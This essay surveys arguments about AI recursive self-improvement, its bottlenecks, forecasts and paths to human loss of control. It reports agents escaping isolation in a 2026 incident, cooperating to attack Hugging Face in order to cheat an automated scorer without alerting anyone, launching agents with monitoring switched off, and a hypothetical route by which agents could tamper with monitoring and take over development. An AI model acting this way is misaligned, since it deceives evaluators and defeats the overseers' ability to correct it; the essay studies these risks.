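Training compute poses a harder problem. Some algorithmic improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of this progress might therefore stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this could halve the returns to software research and might well block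 an explosion. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of these returns from 3 to 1.7 for a similar reason, so halving their final estimate of 1.2 would partly count the effect twice. Even so, 1.2 is only just above one, the level below which progress would not accelerate. But developers may have found methods that suit ever-larger models because they needed such methods, and they would look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed.

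In 2025, Forethought put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. It defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) within a year and without more hardware.

### Work that still needs people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

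speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that 90% instantly, the remaining 10% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only 10 times as fast. If AI can do 99% of the work, the limit rises to 100 times. So once AI is fast, automating another few per cent of the work helps more than making the AI even faster.

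Anthropic says it has already run into this effect. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, and staff using AI also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. A company could automate its bottlenecks one after another, and Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing them over time. But automating review to save time also removes a point at which people could notice a problem.

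Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead assumes that plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. AI can do some share of the tasks, and people move to the rest. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 90% of the tasks would raise research output by up to 0.1^(−1/0.39), or about 370 times, compared with ten times under Amdahl's law. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how well work on one task can compensate for too little on another.

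In this model, progress can keep accelerating even if AI never takes over every task, as long as the share of tasks that needs people shrinks fast enough. Efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of compute, must also rise fast enough, because automating more tasks spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly. The rates of return on capability and efficiency must both exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals include values below one.

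An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out any bottleneck in compute for experiments or training, which would presumably lower the 49%. The capability estimate also relies on METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people. That ranking may be a poor guide to what AI will automate last, since choosing an experiment can take a few minutes and still require years of experience.

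### Research taste

Choosing experiments well is the part of AI research that sceptics most often expect to remain human. They argue that an AI that can do everything except decide what is worth doing is a very good assistant, and that better assistants would not make the process self-sustaining. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement. One reason they might not, according to Forethought, is that there is plenty of code to train on but much less material that demonstrates good research taste.

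Anthropic's main reply is that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never developed good research taste, people could spend nearly all their time setting direction while it did the rest. That would make research much faster, but by the logic of Amdahl's law, the speedup would be limited unless the human share of the work kept shrinking.

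Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rising scores on its test of next steps in research weakly support this. Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas favorably compared with human ones, and another that found models weak in both taste and execution. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

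An AI with poor research taste can partly compensate by trying many ideas, and Conitzer points out that human researchers also stumble on good ideas this way. But every failed attempt uses compute. If chips are scarce, poor taste and the shortage of experiments make each other worse, so an assessment that treats them as separate obstacles may underestimate their combined effect.

Taste may also matter more for some improvements than for others. An AI can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, but may need a large training run to tell whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it plausible that AI will speed up narrow, measurable progress first and remain less useful for major breakthroughs. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, likewise expects AI to become far better than people at coding tasks while software work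 stays under largely the same constraints. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since finding security flaws is also a task whose results a computer can check.

### Retraining from scratch

A better training method helps little until someone trains a model with it, and training a leading model took about three months in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the resulting delay. It starts from a rough estimate that, if retraining were not needed, software efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double.

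If models have to be retrained, the training runs have to get faster too. A developer can use one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a more capable model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. This assumes that training can still be split across as many chips. The delay matters more in extreme scenarios where the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, because retraining raises that to two.

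The 20% figure also depends on companies gradually shortening their training runs as progress speeds up. Forethought's spreadsheet model instead starts with sudden full automation, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In one case without retraining, the model takes 5 months to reach its end point, where capability becomes infinite. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take three months when it begins.

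Some improvements avoid the delay because they don't require a new model. Ord notes that an AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds, whereas better pretraining takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the model changes. Retraining would therefore probably slow the process but not stop it. The extra months would still help anyone trying to test each successor before it builds the next.

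### Training on model output

A model's output tends to leave out some of the rare facts and unusual cases in its training data. If its successor trains only on that output, the successor loses a little more, and mistakes accumulate from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. It could stop a loop in which each model's training data comes entirely from the previous model.

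Real systems rarely work like that. Yang and colleagues describe three ways for a model to get training data: select it from existing material, collect it by acting in an environment and observing the results, or write it. Selected text still comes mainly from people. One project used a model to filter web pages, then trained a small model on them that scored 64% on a standard knowledge test with 40% less compute than the previous best. When a model acts in an environment, the feedback comes from outside it, such as the result of running a program it wrote. Collapse is mainly a danger when the model writes its own data and nothing independent checks it.

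A more serious version of the data objection concerns quality. Much of the recent gain in efficiency may have come from better data, which developers obtained by filtering human writing or paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought replies that AI could do this by thinking for longer about each example, and that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

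New techniques could also slow the loop. Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI invented a replacement, its successor might have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. Current models need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, so they could become worse at AI research just after making a major discovery. They could generate a large and varied set of examples, but this would take compute, and purely synthetic data often works less well than a mixture that includes human data.

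Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without preventing acceleration. If every step takes 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. This is correct if the handicap stays the same. But if better data becomes harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human ability, the handicap grows with each step and becomes another source of diminishing returns, which could stop the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has evidence from AI above the human level to check this.

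### Chips and electricity

So far these arguments have mostly assumed a fixed stock of chips, but the stock is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at four to five times a year since 2010. That pace can't continue indefinitely unless the supply of chips grows faster.

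Anthropic's scenario in which progress stalls includes slow chip production, slow electricity grid expansion, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Political resistance is another obstacle, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. This is limited reassurance, since a shortage of power or chips might not show up in those measurements until it began to slow progress.

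A chip shortage would slow the money loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips, more than the software loop, which by definition uses the chips a company already has. Davidson and Houlden estimated how many years of progress software alone could compress into one, assuming no growth in compute. They think ten years of progress is possible, but rule out 30 unless there is a major change in how AI works. If they are right, halting construction would not by itself prevent dangerously fast progress within a year.

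### The charge of marketing

A different objection is that the whole subject is hype. The companies that warn about self-improving AI want investors to value them highly, and on this view their warnings about superintelligence are advertising that makes their technology look powerful. Much of their evidence is internal, and nobody has seen a closed loop produce a better frontier model.

A product powerful enough to be dangerous may also sound extremely valuable, so a company could have a reason to advertise the damage its product can do, though Conitzer doubts that any would. Conitzer's other points are stronger. Many of the employees who raise concerns seem sincere, and some act against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".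 Hacking incidents have also shown that earlier warnings about AI and cybersecurity described a real danger.

Conitzer admits that the direct evidence for recursive self-improvement is weaker. Models can program, prove theorems and write papers, but none of this shows that a model can design a significantly better successor on its own. But because scale matters a lot, an AI might not need radically new ideas to build a better model. A few important efficiency gains might be enough, if it had a company's chips to train on.

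The criticism that claims about recursive self-improvement are marketing is a reason to discount companies' predictions. It is much weaker against results that outsiders can check, and it doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell reach similar conclusions. The criticism that these claims are speculative is fairer, because every estimate of what happens after full automation extrapolates beyond anything anyone has observed.

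### Forecasts that disagree

In May 2026, Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance that an AI "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. This forecast is about ability. Even with such a system, a company could require people to approve each step, which would keep the loop open.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a more aggressive forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding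 up research at one company. That speed-up is hard to measure with certainty, which makes the forecast uncertain too.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) conducted in April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

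Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasts use different milestones. AI could take over AI research, which has plenty of code and quick tests, long before it outperforms good lawyers, teachers and managers, so Clark's forecast and the panel's are compatible. But the AI Futures Project's second forecast also covers nearly all tasks, and uses top experts as the standard, so it does conflict with the panel's. The panel answered about half a year earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's advances in mathematics, which may explain some of the disagreement.

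None of these forecasts concerns acceleration itself. In an August 2025 survey that did cover it, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those answers are now old for this subject, and nobody seems to have asked the same people again. The AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that can replace the best researchers will be the first that can be clearly tested, at the end of 2027.

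## Tracing how people could lose control

Fast progress alone doesn't make people lose control of AI. A company whose research ran ten times as fast could still correct its models or switch them off, provided its staff understood them and were free to stop. Safety writers give several arguments for why this might no longer be true once AI does the research. Each argument rests on its own premises, so one can fail while the others hold. Anthropic writes more generally that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", as quoted in 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*.

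### What researchers worry about

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

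| Concern | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
| Whoever automated research first could gain lasting power | 6 |
| People would lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure would win out over safety | 3 |

Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A larger group, mostly academics, accepted that it was possible but were not very worried, often because they expected a shortage of compute, data or good research ideas to hold it back. One researcher at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing view" and expected a gradual change that people could observe.

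The sample was not random. Some participants had published on the subject, and others came through the researchers' contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. People who think the idea is silly were presumably less likely to spend an hour discussing it, so two out of 25 is poor evidence of how rare that opinion is. Only one person, Field, sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified participants' positions on some questions. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, although it came up in only six interviews. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for the proportions, and it predates most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

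### Too little time to correct mistakes

Chan and colleagues set out the risk more fully in September 2026. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They argue that an intelligence explosion would leave society less time to steer and adapt to AI, would weaken human oversight of AI systems, and could erode the checks that keep any one state or company from dominating the others.

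The worry about time depends on the premises that people learn how a new kind of AI goes wrong largely by watching it go wrong, and that this learning can't speed up as much as the development of new models. Suppose it takes six months to notice a fault and find a way to train it out. If a new model arrives every six months, the fault gets into one more model before the fix is ready, but if a new model arrives every month, the fault gets into six more.

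Conitzer gives some support to the first premise. Leading models have failed in several new ways over the past two years, and Conitzer is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. For example, models that reason at length before answering have reasoned themselves into acting against their safety training.

AI can also do safety research, as Anthropic's April 2026 trial showed. If it sped up safety and capability research by the same factor, people would fall no further behind, but the factors may well differ. If AI took over 90% of capability research and half of safety research, and did its share instantly, then by Amdahl's law capability research would go ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. Those shares are invented, but there is a reason to expect a gap. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, whereas deciding whether a model would behave as well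 outside a test as inside one takes judgement.

Conitzer has a more basic objection to having AI do all the research on alignment, which is the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Building the AI that does this research is itself alignment work, and it would be the last alignment work that people did. They would have to get it right without knowing what sort of AI would follow. Conitzer thinks an automated process would be better than nothing, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

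Bottlenecks may leave more time than the argument assumes. As long as a large training run takes three months, a company can't produce a new generation of models every few weeks. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society longer to respond. These points weaken the argument considerably if progress is only two or three times as fast as before. They weaken it less if agents find large improvements that need no retraining, or if a company spends the extra months building the next model instead of studying the current one.

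### Approval without understanding

People can also lose control while they still approve everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them. The paper uses "handoff" to mean a company's gradual delegation of all its AI R&D to the agents it runs internally, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Handoff is complete, and the loop closed, when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

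Companies have gone further in handing AI the tasks themselves than any other part of AI R&D. Anthropic estimates that AI does at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of its AI R&D, though often under close direction. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

Review is also shifting from people to AI systems. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one to two per thousand. AI systems then filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents' work went on to further review.

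These figures cover only checks for dangerous behaviour. People see more of the work than the figures count, because engineers also read the code that agents write for them. A good screening system should also clear most of what it examines, but it is hard to know whether this one passes on the right 50 transcripts. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

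The argument that approval becomes a formality has three premises: agents produce more than people can read, people therefore depend on AI to select and explain what they see, and people tend to accept what it recommends. There is good evidence for the first. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them. For the third premise, they cite a trial in which each AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced people depends on how often they would have chosen the same option anyway.

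*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that companies intend for people to lose control of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, and neither has enough staff to watch all the agents doing that work. Piper imagines a research director reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models and receiving another almost before finishing the first. Each report might claim that two years' work had taken two weeks, and the director would have no independent way to check.

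But people can keep control without reading everything. The head of a large company reads hardly any of its code and can still cancel a product. At OpenAI, people oversee research priorities, the evaluation of results, and decisions to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. Pistillo and colleagues agree that companies have delegated decisions less than anything else, and Anthropic reports that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of AI R&D that the company measures. The loop would stay open if people kept a few decisions for themselves, such as whether to start a large training run or weaken the monitoring of agents.

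This is a good reply as long as the people deciding have an independent source of information. A chief executive hears from rival managers, auditors and customers, but someone approving a successor model might hear only from copies of its predecessor.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing whether a company's approval process catches bad proposals. The company would slip deliberately flawed proposals in among those its agents submit, then count how many its decision-makers reject. American airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo has run tests like this on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published one for the people who review what the monitors flag.

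A company-wide average can also hide a closed loop. If AI leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project or all of the tasks in a few projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

Their statement that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028 is less convincing. They cite Clark's forecast and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but both concern what AI will be able to do rather than which decisions companies will let it make.

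### Access to the next model

An agent needs access to a company's code, chips and tests to do much AI R&D, and a saboteur would want the same access. According to the argument from access, some of these agents may also be misaligned, and developers can't reliably tell which. As evidence, Pistillo and colleagues cite a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models.

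A misaligned agent could hold back safety research, tamper with the data used to train a successor, or help a dangerous successor pass its tests. A successor that passed only because the agent had corrupted its tests would be dangerous even if its aims were quite different from the agent's.

An agent can keep running for hours after its behaviour is detected. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's agents have also launched other agents with the monitoring switched off. Companies can limit the danger with ordinary precautions, such as denying an agent that writes training code permission to change the tests, much as a bank does not let one employee both request and approve a payment. But such rules slow work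 down, and agents skilled at hacking might get round them.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that none of this requires a closed loop, or even recursive self-improvement, and think the risks could begin to appear with today's agents. People could also lose control of an AI that ran power stations or weapons and had no role in AI R&D. But AI R&D is an unusually bad place for a misaligned agent, because the harm can spread further than it would from a power station. A compromised agent that shapes new models could affect every customer who later uses them.

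### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of agents escaping their limits had little to do with self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

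Most of the agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack were looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that she had expected the agents to be after the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to get those. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment and continued anyway. None alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

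This supports the argument from access in an important respect. The agents went far beyond their task, cooperated without being told to, and worked hard to deceive an automated evaluator. In a closed loop, an automated evaluator would decide whether each successor was fit to use.

The incident is not evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. Cotra describes the agents as trying to pass a test and reports no attempt to train a successor or influence its aims. Der Spiegel (2026) used the incident to ask whether today's models are paving the way for more powerful versions of themselves, but the incident doesn't show whether they are. A later break-in to OpenAI's own systems might be more relevant to who controls AI R&D, but the investigation did not cover it.

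Cotra does think such agents could gain control over later models, but presents this as a personal opinion. A group of agents would first establish itself secretly inside an AI company. It would tamper with the company's security and monitoring, then draw in more capable models as the company trained them. As the company delegated more work to these models, the group could end up directing the development of new ones. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are much more speculative, and the company would have to miss or ignore what was happening at each one. However, the agents in July were not trying hard to hide from people, so the investigators' success in reconstructing that attack is weak evidence that they would find a group that was.

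Better isolation would be enough to prevent such incidents in many tests. But *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent them as agents become more capable. Isolation is also harder to apply to AI R&D, because an agent needs the company's code and chips to do the work.

### The objection to "rogue"

Many reports said the agents had "gone rogue". Moody (2026), writing for Techdirt, takes the incidents seriously but calls this phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli argues that describing AI systems in human terms shifts accountability away from the companies that designed them. Navaroli quotes the Associated Press's warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

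Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, goes further and argues that people call behaviour "rogue" when it was unexpected but nobody had restricted it. That may be true of the agents Higgins was writing about, which got into government databases, but it does not fit the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart.

The main argument for describing agents in human terms is that it helps people predict what agents will do. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, points out that agents in the attack formed a hierarchy, argued, and gave up their own chances of success to help the group. This would not surprise someone who thinks of agents as roughly human, but someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke compares such descriptions to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which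 doesn't imply that the company has a mind. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but called one popular account "dangerously misleading" because of its human language.

The arguments about loss of control don't depend on the word "rogue". They require agents that act outside their instructions and resist correction, whatever is or isn't going on inside them. But the critics are right that the word makes it easy to forget OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI built the agents, set them the test and ran them in an environment that failed to contain them.

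### Pressure to keep going

A company's leaders might continue its research even after realising that they no longer understand it. Competition could lead them to do this if human involvement slows the research and they fear falling behind a rival more than losing control.

Human involvement slows the work. Anthropic found that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Each remaining human step also limits speed more as AI takes over more of the work. If AI works instantly, cutting the human share of the work from 20% to 10% doubles the overall speed, but so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. The last few human checks, which keep the loop open, are therefore the most tempting to remove. Anthropic has also suggested that an early advantage could turn into "a durable lead in AI itself", which makes a short delay look damaging. One professor told Field and colleagues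 that companies would try to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck.

Competition discourages companies from stopping but doesn't rule it out. Pachocki expects AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Stan reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. A company gains nothing from building models first if it loses control of them, and Conitzer's game theory suggests that whether rivals are trapped in a race depends on how much harm they expect. But OpenAI paused after a very public incident, and a gradual loss of understanding might never produce such an incident.

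### Making other dangers worse

The most common concern in the interviews was that if faster AI research brings every new ability sooner, it also brings the dangerous ones sooner. This concern also requires the fewest assumptions. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

A danger's early arrival matters most when the defences against it can't arrive early too. Chan and colleagues compare hacking with biology. In hacking, attack and defence are both mostly digital work, so AI could speed up both. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. A model that could help with a biological attack might also appear before its developer had adequate safeguards against misuse.

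The same reasoning applies to political power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none can plan far better than the rest. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten to attack before it succeeded. If a government had automated its main functions, its leaders would need fewer people to cooperate in order to seize or keep power.

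Chan and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. Even a superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations, so new technology might not arrive much faster. AI could also help institutions adapt. If knowledge of how to build advanced AI spreads quickly, that might prevent any single company or state from keeping a decisive lead.

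The argument about other dangers also gives only limited support to concerns about loss of control. It applies to any acceleration, including one from buying more chips. People could misuse an AI that obeyed them perfectly, so seizing power with AI is a different danger from being unable to correct or stop it. The two dangers can still combine, because a government or regulator that has lost its power can't step in when a company loses control of its models.

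### Three levels of outcome

The safeguards people need also depend on what recursive self-improvement produces, assuming it doesn't stall. Conitzer's working group proposed conditions ranging from fixing security holes to ensuring that the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe. Conitzer attributes this range to members having three different ideas of what the result would be.

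In the mildest case, the AI is a much more capable version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it can affect the physical world only through equipment that people have already connected to computers. Stronger cybersecurity is a natural safeguard, particularly for laboratories that run experiments automatically. People might also contain such a system by disconnecting it.

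In the next scenario, the AI runs factories, builds robots and perhaps uses them to build more factories. Software patches do little against a system that has its own machines, so people would also need physical controls, for example over what its factories could make and who could cut their power. The AI would still reason in terms that people understand, so they could read its plans, challenge them and refuse permission.

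In the most extreme scenario, people can't follow the AI's thinking at all. Conitzer compares them to a dog whose owner wants its opinion on whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it can't say anything useful about the move. Human approval is then no safeguard, even if the AI is well-intentioned and keeps asking for it. Monitors that search an AI's reasoning for bad intentions could fail too, because the reasoning might use concepts that neither the monitors nor their designers have. A lack of robots might not limit the AI either, because it could get people to build things they don't understand. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact*, in which people build a machine from alien plans without knowing what it will do.

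Preparing for the most extreme outcome would not protect against the mildest. Suppose researchers learned how to give an AI exactly the aims its developers intended. A criminal could still steal a powerful hacking system, retrain it, and use it against a hospital with poor security.

Conitzer does not know how anyone would show that one of these outcomes is more likely than another, and doubts that many people have tried. Anthropic appears to expect something near the mild end, since it predicts in its essay that for most people bottlenecks will still set "the felt pace of this future". If that expectation is wrong, a company could harden its networks, keep a person in charge of approvals and meet every condition it had set itself, and still be unprepared.

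## Checking whether a successor keeps its predecessor's aims

People can learn how a model behaves by testing it. If that model then builds its successor, they also need to know whether its traits will persist, fade or grow over successive models. A habit of cutting corners that is a nuisance in one model could be dangerous ten models later, if each model passed on a slightly stronger version. The habit could also disappear, as could good traits such as honesty. People can check for these changes as long as they inspect every new model. In a closed loop, the AI also does the inspecting, and development may be moving too fast for people to repeat its checks.

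### The Gödel machine

The tidiest theoretical answer is a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula for how much reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

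For each possible rewrite of the machine's code, the proof searcher looks for a proof that making the change now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The value of leaving the code as it is includes the value of searching for longer, so the proof also shows that the machine would not do better by waiting for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms.

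A Gödel machine would tend to keep its aims, because it evaluates every rewrite with the utility function it already has. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general would do the same, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. But if the designers specified the wrong utility function, the machine would preserve that error too.

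The machine also has to ignore any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many other proofs would take too long to find. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either", but people often adopt improvements without proof. Researchers found that the transformer beat earlier designs by training some and comparing the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests rather than proofs.

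### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found a deeper difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is acceptable, and it is building a successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a successor it could predict completely would be no cleverer than the agent itself. So it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves acceptable really is acceptable.

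Löb's theorem rules this out. For any formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic, and any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If the agent had its general guarantee, it could prove, for every action, that the action is acceptable if its successor proves it acceptable. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is acceptable, including disastrous ones. An agent with consistent logic therefore can't have the guarantee.

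The theorem shows only that the predecessor cannot prove in this general way that its successor is safe; the successor may still be safe. The predecessor could avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker logic, which it can prove sound using its own stronger one. But each generation would then have to reason with a weaker logic than the last, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement.

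Simple fixes can create new problems. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a model in which some naive approaches prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites of itself. Others let it postpone an important task forever, because each day it reasons that its future self will do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that treats an agent's ability to reason reliably about its future versions as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe.

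Later work relaxed the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on such trust. In the paper, an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

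Demski and colleagues' simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it would do in every situation it might face. They assume that the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could achieve the same outcome by choosing a policy that behaves that way from the start. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

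Demski and colleagues have to assume that an agent that decides one step at a time won't fail to coordinate with itself. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they yield much practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this sort would show only that an agent doesn't want to change its aims, which is a problem if the aims are wrong. Demski and colleagues suggest that knowing when people can justifiably trust an AI may be even more important.

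Neither theory fits trained neural networks well. A language model has no list of axioms and no explicit utility function. Nobody knows how to state "the successor is honest" as a theorem about a model's trained weights, let alone prove it. The theories also assume that an agent's aims change only when the agent decides to change them, but when one model helps train another, traits can be passed on or lost without either model choosing this. The theories are still right that nobody can list in advance everything a more capable successor will do, so trust in it has to rest on more than a set of checked cases.

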